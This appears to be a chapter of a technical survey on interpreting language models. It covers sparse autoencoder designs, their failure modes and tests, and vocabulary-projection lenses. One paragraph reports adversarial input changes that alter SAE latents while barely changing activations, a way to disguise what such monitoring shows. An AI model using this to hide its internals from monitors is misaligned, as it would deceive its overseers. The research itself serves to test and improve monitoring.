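The best-tested remedy is the Matryoshka SAE, whose early latents must reconstruct the activations without the later ones. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the problem this design is meant to prevent. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary dictionary of 300 latents had one for female words, such as "she", "girl" and "Lily". In a dictionary of 1,000 latents, "Lily" had its own latent, and the latent for female words no longer fired on it.

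Suppose "female words" is an early latent in a Matryoshka SAE and "Lily" is a later one. If the "female words" latent didn't fire on "Lily", the error would increase in every smaller dictionary that lacks the "Lily" latent. In a toy model with a known hierarchy, the Matryoshka SAE's general latents kept firing alongside specific ones, while an ordinary SAE's general latents stopped firing when specific ones fired. On Gemma 2 2B, at 40 active latents per token, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption than ordinary ones, but their reconstruction was slightly worse and they took somewhat longer to train.

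*Feature Hedging* identifies another drawback of Matryoshka SAEs. Their smallest dictionaries are very narrow, so they hedge. Hedging adds some of the specific feature to the general latent's encoder, whereas absorption subtracts it, so Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. They trained SAEs with five nested dictionaries, from 128 to 32,768 latents. The best compromise gave each dictionary about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one, so the smallest had about a third of the largest one's weight. These SAEs still scored well on absorption and beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on several other tests. The researchers don't expect a single setting to remove both faults for every latent.

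Some of those other tests are weak evidence. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the main measures of overall quality in SAEBench, the standard test suite. One of the tests that favoured the balanced version, Targeted Probe Perturbation, can give an SAE a lower score the longer it trains. When he compared four similar Matryoshka designs, only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished them, and four of those measured reconstruction. He didn't check the absorption test, so small differences in absorption between designs also need caution.

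A tree-structured SAE builds the hierarchy into the dictionary. In *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026), training assigns specific latents to more general parents, and a latent can fire only when its parent does. If "short" is assigned to "starts with S", it can't fire while "starts with S" is off. Absorption is still possible, because training might assign "short" to a different parent or to none. On GPT-2 Small, the tree-structured SAEs had about as little absorption as Matryoshka SAEs and reconstructed the activations better. They also had more latents that never fire, because a latent assigned to the wrong parent may be blocked whenever it would otherwise fire.

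A tree can also suggest relationships that don't exist. In one of these SAEs, a latent for time words, such as "today" and "morning", was active whenever a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat" was. But it fired only weakly on those political words, and the two concepts are unrelated. Cao and colleagues therefore also require the parent's direction to match that of a probe trained on the specific concept. More pairs passed this test in their SAEs than in the others, though some still failed.

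Attribution-guided distillation starts from Matryoshka SAEs and reuses the latents that most affect the model's predictions. Martin-Linares and Ling found a core of 197 such latents, then trained new SAEs around it, keeping the core's encoder directions fixed. The new SAEs had better absorption scores than standard Matryoshka SAEs. They also did better on RAVEL, which tests whether latents can change one fact about something, such as the country a city is in, without changing others.

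Finding the core took a lot of compute because of the repeated retraining, but reusing it takes no more than training a standard Matryoshka SAE. In the sparsest of the new SAEs, written explanations scored much lower at predicting the latents' activity. The main comparison also exempted the core from the sparsity limit, which removes the incentive to switch its latents off, but SAEs without the exemption showed similar trends. The fixed encoder directions may explain part of the improvement, since absorption works by changing the general latent's encoder. They would also preserve any gaps in the core latents' firing that developed in earlier rounds.

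## Whether a dictionary finds the model's units or imposes its own

Calling a latent split or absorbed assumes that the model has its own units, which a better dictionary would recover. But an SAE could also find readable latents because the text has a sparse structure that the model merely passes along. A latent can therefore have an accurate label even if the model doesn't compute with it.

### The giraffe argument

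Imagine a model that draws whatever animal the user names. Its first thirty layers work out what to draw and summarise the result in fifty numbers, such as size, furriness and tail length. The next thirty layers turn those numbers into a picture. These later layers have no part specific to giraffes or any other animal. If someone set the fifty numbers to describe a unicorn, the model would draw one, even if its training data contained no unicorns.

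Suppose someone trains an SAE on the second half while people ask for many kinds of animal. The dictionary would probably have latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger dictionary might add "fat giraffe". Such latents lower the sparsity penalty, just as a "blue square" latent did compared with separate latents for "blue" and "square". With fifty perpendicular measurements instead of two, each with a strength of 1, using one latent for the whole combination reduces the penalty from 50 to about 7.1.

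The "giraffe" latent would fire when its label predicts, and raising it would probably make the model draw a giraffe, so the label would pass most tests. But understanding how the model draws requires the fifty measurements, which the dictionary has replaced with a list of animals.

The best reply is that a language model does many different tasks, and any one text involves only a few of them. Tail length is irrelevant to a text about Latin grammar, for example, so the measurements are sparse across all texts, even though they are active together whenever the model deals with an animal. A dictionary also has a limited number of latents, and using a thousand for individual animals would leave fewer for everything else, so using fifty for the measurements might be better. This is a good reason to expect some latents to match the model's own variables, but it gets weaker as dictionaries grow,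 because a very large dictionary has room for the thousand animals.

### The strong feature hypothesis

The giraffe argument is an objection to the strong feature hypothesis. This hypothesis combines the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that every variable a model computes with is a direction, with the claim that each of these directions has a single meaning, which people can recognise from the inputs that activate the direction. If both are true, a long enough catalogue of labelled directions would describe the model completely. Few researchers would defend the hypothesis in this form, but any plan to make a model safe by listing and checking all its features depends on something like it.

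Either claim could be false. A program that repeats an operation keeps a counter of the repetitions left. A network could store such a counter as a direction, as the first claim requires, but the texts that activate that direction most would have nothing obvious in common, because the counter corresponds to nothing in the text.

The first claim would be false if a model could encode knowledge without having a variable for it. A chess program may choose one move over another because of the result of a search through thousands of positions. It has a variable for the choice, but perhaps none for the reason. In that case, a catalogue of the program's features would omit the reason, however long the catalogue was. Language models may not search in this way, but the example shows that competent behaviour doesn't require an explicit representation of everything that produces it.

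SAEs can be useful even if the hypothesis is false, as long as some of the model's variables are directions. But in that case a readable latent may not be one of those variables, so researchers need other evidence that it comes from the model.

### Training the same dictionary twice

One simple test is to train a dictionary again and see whether the same latents appear. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on one layer of the small language model Pythia 160M. Both had 32,768 latents and saw the same data in the same order. Only their random starting weights (set by a number called the seed) differed. If SAEs uncover a fixed list of features, the two dictionaries should contain the same latents in a different order.

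To compare two dictionaries, Paulo and Belrose paired every latent in one with a latent in the other, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once with the encoder directions and once with the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42% of the latents were shared. In dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for the larger Llama 3 8B, 30% were. The threshold isn't especially strict, since a cosine similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees, and unrelated directions in such large spaces usually have a similarity close to zero. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine SAEs for the smaller model, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

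Many unshared latents are readable. One responds to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.87 out of 1, although its partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.1. The model may have far more features than one dictionary can hold, so that each dictionary contains a different selection of real ones. But if dictionaries were sampling from a fixed list, we would expect larger ones to overlap more, and Paulo and Belrose found that they overlap less.

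Overlap also depends on the SAE's design. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations for each input. Earlier studies found that over 90% of latents recurred in smaller dictionaries with a sparsity penalty. Longer training also increased overlap.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how the amount of training data affects SAEs. For Gemma-2-2B, an SAE trained on 5 million tokens preserved the model's predictions nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of its latents closely matched latents in the larger run. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. So a dictionary can reconstruct activations well with much less data than it takes for its set of latents to stabilize.

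Ghosh and colleagues also prove that more data eventually brings such dictionaries into agreement, under conditions that include the training objective having a single best dictionary, apart from the order of its latents. That may not be true of real activations. They cite Gerasimov and colleagues, who found that the latents that change with the seed contribute little to reconstruction and cluster in small subspaces that do recur across seeds. For example, one dictionary could describe positions in a plane by how far north and east they are, while another uses north-east and north-west. Both would describe the same plane from the model, using axes that come from the dictionary.

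### Dictionaries for untrained models

Even perfect agreement between seeds wouldn't show that the latents reflect anything the model has learned, because every dictionary could be picking up the same structure in the text. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training SAEs on models that had learned nothing. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced their weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They also used the models' initial weights from before training. As a control, they gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared, even if that token had appeared before.

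A language model wrote explanations for 100 latents from each SAE, then used each explanation to judge whether marked words in other texts activate the latent. In the larger models, explanations scored about as well for random networks as for trained ones, while the control scored close to chance. In small models, the trained networks had a clearer advantage.

A random network can have readable latents because multiplying by a matrix preserves sparse sums. Suppose an activation vector is a sum of directions **f**_i with strengths z_i, and only a few of the strengths are above zero. If the next step multiplies the vector by a matrix W, the result is

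W**x** = W(Σ z_i **f**_i) = Σ z_i (W**f**_i)

Multiplying by any matrix, even a random one, changes the directions but not their strengths, which stay just as sparse. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, but in Heap and colleagues' small simulations, random networks seemed to preserve the sparse structure or even strengthen it. The simplest sparse structure is which word is present, and a latent that fires only on "man" is very easy to explain.

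Explanation scores did not reflect a real difference between the trained and random models. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, while in random ones the latents remained specific to one or a few tokens. They say that SAEs may capture more in trained models than in random ones, and conclude only that a high average score doesn't prove that they do. Their result casts the most doubt on latents that respond to a single word. It's hard to see how a random network could produce a latent like the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, which responds to descriptions of the bridge in several languages.

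### When the right features are known

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data, so they knew which directions the SAEs should find. They generated 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. The SAEs had the right size and sparsity for this data, with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time.

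The researchers compared TopK with three other designs. BatchTopK keeps the largest activations across a whole batch of inputs, JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent, and the Matryoshka SAE uses nested dictionaries.

| Design | True features recovered when all are equally common | True features recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7–9% |

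In the first test, the three designs that failed still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. One of them, BatchTopK, had only 3 latents that closely matched a true feature. In the second test, all four designs explained about 71%, although TopK recovered around five times as many features as the others. We therefore can't tell from explained variance whether a dictionary has found the right features.

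The SAEs recovered almost exclusively the most common features, which makes the figure of 7–9% less bad than it sounds. Feature frequencies in this test ranged from about 3 in a million inputs to 6 in a hundred. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all feature occurrences, and the most common 43% account for almost 99%. A dictionary with only the common features could therefore describe much of the activity in a typical input, but it would be useless to someone looking for a rare concept, and its reconstruction score would not show that the rare features were missing.

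The test leaves out the correlations between features that real models presumably have. On a separate benchmark with correlated features, TopK again came closest to the true directions. The other designs did much worse, although they explained 77% to 89% of the variance.

### Dictionaries that are partly random

Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had deliberately restricted training:

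- In the *Frozen Decoder* version, each latent keeps its random starting direction, and training adjusts only the encoder.
- In the *Soft-Frozen Decoder* version, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.
- In the *Frozen Encoder* version, the encoder's weights stay random, so each latent responds to a random direction. Training adjusts only its threshold and the decoder.

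If the standard tests measured whether an SAE had found the model's features, the ordinary SAE should win easily. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 latents, trained on the middle of Gemma-2-2B:

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-Frozen Decoder | Frozen Decoder | Frozen Encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
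| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Probing is the accuracy with which the best single latent predicts a property such as the sentiment of a review. Editing is the score on RAVEL, the test of changing one fact without disturbing others. On a fourth measure, how well written explanations predict when a latent fires, the fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the best restricted version 0.87. (The paper also gives 0.88.)

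These results cast doubt on the tests. A dictionary with random directions can score 0.69 on probing, so a score of 0.72 is weak evidence that an SAE's directions are the model's own. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that with tens of thousands of latents, some will match a concept by chance. Experiments on another layer and on Llama-3-8B gave broadly similar results. Although TopK SAEs succeeded on artificial data, they had no clear advantage over their restricted versions.

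But no single restricted version does well on everything. The Frozen Decoder comes closest on probing but does poorly on editing, while the Soft-Frozen Decoder does the reverse. Korznikov and colleagues also found that the fully trained SAEs' advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing.

The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with almost any other direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, so the decoder can still learn a good deal. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a similarity of only about 0.3 with a new direction. Explained variance fell to 0.69 and the probing score to 0.64, but the editing score fell only to 0.68, which supports their criticism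 of the editing test.

A latent's label depends more on the encoder than the decoder, because the encoder determines which texts activate the latent. Both versions with restricted decoders have fully trained encoders, so it isn't surprising that people or language models can explain their latents. The Frozen Encoder is the version with random activation patterns, and only about 30% of its latents had an explanation that scored above 0.7, where guessing would score 0.5. Learning does make latents easier to explain, though some random ones can be explained too.

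Some of the near-ties on editing also mean little. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves others alone, so edits that changed nothing would score about 0.5. In Llama-3-8B, the test could hardly have distinguished a good dictionary from a useless one. One restricted SAE explained none of the variance and did no better than chance on probing, but it still scored 0.485 on editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE.

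Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Two dictionaries can get the same score with very different latents, so the results leave open whether the fully trained latents match the model's variables. Anyone who claims that they match now needs evidence beyond good scores.

A result from Korznikov and colleagues also suggests why dictionaries depend on the seed. They found that an ordinary JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance after 5% of its training, when most of its directions were still close to their random starting points. By the end of training, it explained 86%. If an SAE can reach most of its final performance without moving its latents far, different starting points will lead to different dictionaries.

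### What each design can detect

The design of the encoder also limits which concepts an SAE can find. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) works out the assumptions built into several designs about how a model arranges its concepts.

In a standard (ReLU) or JumpReLU SAE, a latent fires when the projection onto its encoder direction exceeds a threshold, so the inputs that activate it all lie on one side of a flat boundary. Suppose a model represents temperature along a single direction, with cold at 1, mild at 2 and hot at 3. One latent can fire above 2.5 and another below 1.5, but no latent along that direction can fire for mild temperatures alone. A researcher who finds no "mild" latent might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't distinguish mild from hot.

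In a TopK SAE, only a fixed number of latents can fire on each input, so whether one fires depends on the others. This lets the SAE separate concepts that lie at different angles, even where a flat boundary would fail. But the number is the same for every input, although some concepts may need only one dimension and others several. Hindupur and colleagues designed SpaDE to handle both concepts that a flat boundary can't separate and concepts that need different numbers of dimensions, and in their tests it found concepts that the other designs had missed. Two researchers who study the same model can therefore get different lists of concepts just by choosing different kinds of SAE.

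### Weekdays on a circle

The days of the week don't fit the idea that each concept has its own direction. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) studied activations in Llama 3.1 8B and found weekdays arranged in a circle, temperatures and years along curves, and colours on a curved surface organised by hue and lightness. They call these shapes manifolds. When they moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed gradually. This shows that positions between the days have meaning in the model, although a network's predictions usually change smoothly with its activations anyway.

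A dictionary could represent the weekdays in several ways. Imagine the seven days as points on a clock face:

| How the dictionary represents the circle | Latents | Active for Wednesday | How the latents look to an interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Two, for horizontal and vertical position | Both | Hard to name |
| Clean tiling | Seven, one for each day | "Wednesday" | Very easy to name |
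| Dilution | A dozen or more, covering overlapping stretches | Several, such as "midweek" and "Wednesday or Thursday" | Plausible but redundant |

In *capture*, a small, fixed group of latents gives the position of every point on the curve. In *tiling*, each latent covers only one part of the curve. Bhalla and colleagues call tiling *dilution* when many latents overlap and no small group accounts for the whole curve.

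The dictionary with the labels "Monday", "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" has the cleanest labels here, but it hides the circle, because the labels don't show that the model places Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday. The two latents that preserve the circle would probably get poor explanations, because each is active to some degree for every day. Similarly, "giraffe" could be one region of a space whose coordinates are the fifty measurements.

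Bhalla and colleagues trained five kinds of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Rebuilding a curve took many more latents than the number of dimensions it occupies. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that respond to the last digit and others that respond to the decade. In experiments with artificial curves, SAEs captured the curves best with an intermediate number of active latents. Too few broke the curves into separate pieces, and too many led to dilution.

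They argue that this explains several criticisms of SAEs without making SAEs worthless. There are many equally good ways to cut a circle into pieces, so different seeds can produce different latents for the same circle. Strengthening a single latent can fail to steer the model well because it pushes the activation off the curve instead of along it. As long as the SAE reconstructs the activations accurately, a group of latents together still represents the curve.

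To find such groups, Bhalla and colleagues looked for latents that fire together much more or much less often than their individual frequencies would suggest. Latents that jointly describe a position tend to fire together, while those that cover separate parts of a curve exclude each other. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias. It also found one they hadn't been looking for, which tracks the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the latents' decoder directions did not reveal the groups they already knew.

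This is the best defence of SAEs against the evidence from different seeds, and it fits Gerasimov and colleagues' finding that unstable latents lie in subspaces that recur. But Bhalla and colleagues show only that curves can cause instability, not how much. Their defence also gives up the usual reading of a dictionary, in which each latent is one of the model's units. If the "Wednesday" latent is just where one SAE happened to divide the circle, its label gives true information about when the latent fires, but the model's unit is the circle. Bhalla and colleagues regard grouping latents after training as a workaround until someone develops a method that looks for such shapes directly.

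### The shovel and the yellow shovel

If each active latent stood for a separate concept, the active latents together should list what the model has recognised. Adding "yellow" to "shovel" should then add latents for yellow and leave the shovel latents unchanged. Bolik and colleagues tested this with about 200 nouns, each paired with up to five adjectives. They compared the latents active on the noun in sentences such as "This is a shovel" and "This is a yellow shovel".

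Typically, between 20% and 60% of the noun's latents switched off, and the share grew with the number of adjectives. Absorption could produce this effect if a "yellow shovel" latent replaced a more general one. But latents switched off at similar rates in Matryoshka SAEs, whose design reduces absorption, so absorption probably isn't the main cause.

Some of the change may come from the model rather than the dictionary. A transformer's activations on "shovel" depend on the words before it, and they need not contain everything they would have without "yellow". In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer, so the model may already have used their information. Most of those previously active latents ended up near zero on the noun rather than strongly negative, which suggests that their signal had faded, not that the adjective had suppressed it.

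Sets of latents also failed to match human judgements of typicality, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. For most categories, how much a member's latents overlapped with the category's was almost unrelated to how typical people rated that member. The model's full activations have the same weakness, so this isn't specific to SAEs, but splitting the activations into nameable parts didn't make them more like human concepts.

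Sets of latents can also change when the model's activations hardly do. In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) searched for tiny changes to the input that would alter an SAE's latents. In most scenarios they tried, they could manipulate the resulting interpretation without notably affecting the model's activations. They warn that SAE latents may be unsuitable for monitoring a model without further processing, since someone could disguise what the latents show while barely changing the model's behavior.

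## Reading vectors as words by projecting them onto the vocabulary

Most of the labels so far came from the inputs that activate a unit. In a language model, researchers can also name a vector after the words it makes the model more likely to produce. The model has a matrix that turns its final state into a score for every token in its vocabulary. Researchers can multiply any other vector by that matrix and list the top-scoring tokens, without any example texts.

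### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the best-known version, the logit lens, in *interpreting GPT* (2020). A model normally applies the scoring matrix W_U only after its last layer. The logit lens applies it to the residual stream **h** after any layer ℓ:

p_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(**h**_ℓ))

Here "norm" is the rescaling the model applies before computing its final scores. Softmax turns these scores, or logits, into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results.

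Suppose a model's residual stream has only two numbers and its vocabulary only three tokens, with the vectors (1, 0) for "dog", (0, 1) for "son" and (−1, −1) for "the". The text so far is "He threw a stick for his". Leaving out the normalisation, the lens gives:

| Vector | Scores for "dog", "son", "the" | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| State after the first layer, (0.5, 1) | 0.5, 1, −1.5 | 36%, 59%, 5% |
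| What the second layer adds, (2.5, 0) | 2.5, 0, −2.5 | |
| Final state, (3, 1) | 3, 1, −4 | 88%, 12%, 0.1% |

After the first layer, the lens scores favour "son". The first two rows of scores add up to the third, so we can also read the second layer's contribution separately, and it favours "dog".

In a version of GPT-2 with 48 layers, nostalgebraist found that the early layers gave either nonsense or shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech. By the middle layers, the final answer was often already near the top. After "model with 175", for example, the lens showed "million" before the model settled on a comma. (The correct word was "billion".)

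The post gives two reasons why this works at all. Each layer adds to a shared vector instead of replacing it, so information tends to stay in the same coordinates. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, also favors spreading a change over many layers.

Neither reason guarantees that the intermediate readings make sense. As the post points out, a model could rotate its state at every layer and still perform the same computation, but the intermediate readings would be meaningless. Suppose the first layer in the example stores its two numbers in the opposite order, as (1, 0.5), and the second layer adds (2, 0.5). The final state is still (3, 1), but the lens shows "dog" instead of "son" after the first layer.

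The lens also reads only one position in the text at a time. When a passage repeated the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the lens ranked the word low until the last few layers. The state at the first "plasma" had preserved the word unusually well, so the late layers may have copied it from there. *PatchLens* (2026) also warns that later layers may overwrite the top-ranked token, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token.

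### Two ways to correct for the layer

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) that the logit lens often fails on other models. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word was often the input word.

The lens also gives some words too much probability regardless of the text. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the average probabilities it gave to each token differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by 0.0068 bits. A word can therefore appear in a reading just because the lens produces it everywhere, which makes it useless as a label for a particular state.

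The tuned lens corrects for this by transforming the state before scoring it:

TunedLens(**h**_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ **h**_ℓ + **b**_ℓ)

For each layer, training chooses the matrix A and the constant vector **b** so that the result matches the model's final prediction as closely as possible. This lens had much less bias. Belrose and colleagues also removed the directions that most influenced the lens's output, and found that these tended to have a disproportionate effect on the model's output too.

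But training a lens to match the final prediction rewards it for showing that prediction early, in place of the intermediate steps. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, give an example from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model has to work out that a question is about Mars before it can answer "red". The tuned lens shows "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, while "Mars" ranks lower, if it appears at all. They also found that, in roughly the first third of the model, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came entirely from the constant **b**, which is the same for every input.

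Their alternative, the Jacobian lens, measures what a state does to later outputs. They nudge the residual stream at one position, calculate how the final state changes at that position and all later ones, and average the results over a thousand texts. This gives a matrix for each layer:

J_ℓ = average of ∂**h**_final,t′ / ∂**h**_ℓ,t for t′ ≥ t

They then score J_ℓ **h**_ℓ against the vocabulary in the usual way. The top tokens are words that the state, on average, makes the model more likely to say now or later.

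The version of the toy model with swapped coordinates shows how the three lenses differ. Suppose that its second layer always swaps the two numbers back and adds (2.5, 0):

| Lens | What it does to the state (1, 0.5) | Vector it scores | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Nothing | (1, 0.5) | "dog", 59% |
| Tuned | Swaps the numbers and adds (2.5, 0) | (3, 1) | "dog", 88% |
| Jacobian | Swaps the numbers | (0.5, 1) | "son", 59% |

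The logit lens misreads the coordinates. The tuned lens predicts the output correctly but attributes the second layer's computation to the first. Only the Jacobian lens recovers what the first layer contributed.

Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses on real models using six sets of prompts that require a known intermediate word, which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The Jacobian lens ranked these words higher than the other two lenses did on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was modest on two of them. But it was the worst of the three at predicting the model's next token, and the tuned lens was the best. So a lens that predicts the output well isn't necessarily a good guide to the model's intermediate steps.

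### The words that a neuron promotes

The same projection works on a model's weights. In a transformer's feed-forward layers, each neuron has a set of input weights, called its key, which determine its activation *m*. It also has a set of output weights, called its value vector **v**. The layer adds *m***v** to the residual stream for every neuron. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, label a neuron with the tokens that its value vector promotes. If **e**_w is the vector for token *w*, then adding *m***v** to the state **x** gives

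p(*w*) ∝ exp(**e**_w · **x**) × exp(*m* **e**_w · **v**)

The second factor is the neuron's contribution. In the toy model, a neuron with the value vector (1, 0) and an activation of 2.5 would multiply the odds of "dog" relative to "son" by about 12, because *e*^2.5 is about 12. This calculation gives the effect on the final output only if nothing comes after the neuron. In a real model, the outputs of later layers also depend on what the neuron adds.

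Geva and colleagues took ten value vectors from each layer of GPT-2 and of a model trained on Wikipedia. For each vector, graduate students looked for patterns in the 30 tokens with the highest scores, where a pattern had to include at least four tokens. One GPT-2 vector's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda", "burgers", "bar" and "sushi". They compared these with random vectors that had the same mean and spread:

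| Share of top tokens that fit a pattern | Value vectors | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 37% | 16% |
| Wikipedia model | 55% | 23% |

The difference between value vectors and random vectors is larger for patterns of meaning. In GPT-2, 25% of the top tokens of value vectors fitted such a pattern, compared with 4% for random vectors. In the Wikipedia model, the patterns in random vectors were all lists of names. Still, about 19 of the 30 top tokens for a typical GPT-2 value vector fitted no pattern. Geva and colleagues think they underestimated the number of concepts, because tokens are often rare words, fragments of words or words with several meanings, and the annotators saw them without context. An annotator could tell that "bar" meant a place to drink, for instance, only from the other tokens on the list.

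Even a random vector can look meaningful, because some tokens always score highest when a vector is projected onto the vocabulary. If the scores of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens behaved like independent draws from a normal distribution, the top token for a random vector would score about four standard deviations above the average. Tokens with similar meanings also tend to have similar vectors, so when one scores highly by chance, the others often do too. The sentences furthest along a direction in BERT share topics for the same reason. A list of related words is therefore weak evidence that a vector is meaningful, unless someone has checked how often random vectors produce equally good lists.

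Later layers receive the combined effect of a layer's neurons, which may be unreadable even when the lists for single neurons are readable. Excluding patterns of punctuation and common function words, annotators found patterns covering only 12% of the top tokens for everything a GPT-2 layer adds at once, compared with 37% for single value vectors.

The words a vector promotes can still help control a model. Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's writing almost in half by increasing the weight of just ten value vectors.

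### What a unit responds to and what it promotes

A list of the words a neuron promotes doesn't show when the neuron fires. For example, a neuron could respond to "New" and promote "York", and the label "York" would misdescribe what activates it.

Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, also projected keys onto the vocabulary to read what each neuron responds to. They compared the top 100 tokens for each neuron's key with the top 100 for its value vector in a medium-sized GPT-2. The two lists shared at least 15 tokens for only about 5% of the neurons, but this is far more overlap than the 0.2 tokens that two random lists would share on average. These neurons often concern a single topic, such as months or organs of the body. For the other 95%, the lists may overlap less because the neuron connects one thing to another, or because the output vocabulary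 is a poor way to read what a neuron responds to.

Dar and colleagues got mixed results in another experiment, in which they fine-tuned GPT-2 to judge film reviews and projected the changes in its weights. Many of the changes projected to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence", as expected. But the changes to the value vectors and the attention output weights did not, even though these are the weights that write directly to the residual stream, where the projection should work best.

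When two BERT models were trained from different random starting weights, each layer in one resembled the same layer in the other after projection onto the vocabulary, but the raw weights showed no such match. This is good evidence that the vocabulary provides a common frame of reference for comparing models. It doesn't show that a vector's top words describe it, since shared reference points can make two models comparable whatever those points mean.

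Labels for sparse autoencoder latents can have the same gap. According to the survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), researchers interpret a latent as a "food" concept if its projection gives high scores to "Food" and "food". This kind of label would mislead for the base64 latent that fires on digits, because that latent promotes digits relatively little as the next token. A latent's description needs to include both what it fires on (here, digits) and what it promotes (here, what comes after them).

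The method works best for next-token neurons, which mainly raise the probability of one or a few tokens. Earlier work by Geva and colleagues found value vectors in the upper layers that follow specific next-token patterns. The BERT neuron shared by "these" and "those" is similar. The list "these, those" would describe its effect accurately, while labeling it "grammatical number" would add an interpretation.

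*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) finds that function vectors can steer a model even when the logit lens can't decode them. Researchers add these vectors to a model's state to make it perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. The vectors may change how later layers process the text instead of promoting an answer directly.

### Do multilingual models think in English?

The logit lens often shows English words when a model is reading and writing languages other than English. Wendler and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2024. According to the summary in *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (2024), when Llama 2 models translate between two non-English languages, their intermediate layers first favour the English version of the answer, then gradually shift to the target language.

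Papers have described this result differently. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* says Wendler and colleagues found an abstract "concept space" that lies closer to English than to other languages. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) cites the same work as finding that Llama 2 models "think in English". The first description is more cautious, but the lens can't be used to decide between them because its output is always tokens.

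Suppose a model represents largeness with a vector that belongs to no language. It scores 12 with the English "big", 10 with the Spanish "grande" and 9 with the German "groß". Softmax exaggerates these differences, giving "big" a probability of 84%, "grande" 11% and "groß" 4%. Someone who saw only the top word would conclude that the model was thinking in English, even though the vector is close to all three words.

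The result also depends on which tokens are counted. *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) adds up the probabilities of synonyms in each of 13 languages, so that a language isn't undercounted just because its probability is split between several words. It also applies a threshold of 0.1 to reduce false matches.

*Lost in Multilinguality* compared Llama 2 and BLOOM by identifying the language of the top ten tokens at each layer. With Chinese input, English dominated Llama 2's middle-to-upper layers, while BLOOM had a more varied mixture of languages. In each model, the mixture was similar whatever the input language. The paper infers that multilingual models store facts in a shared concept space that needn't match any one language.

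This inference is reasonable, but Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM, among other models. Still, the lens returning BLOOM's input words can't fully explain the mixture, because the mixture did not change with the input language.

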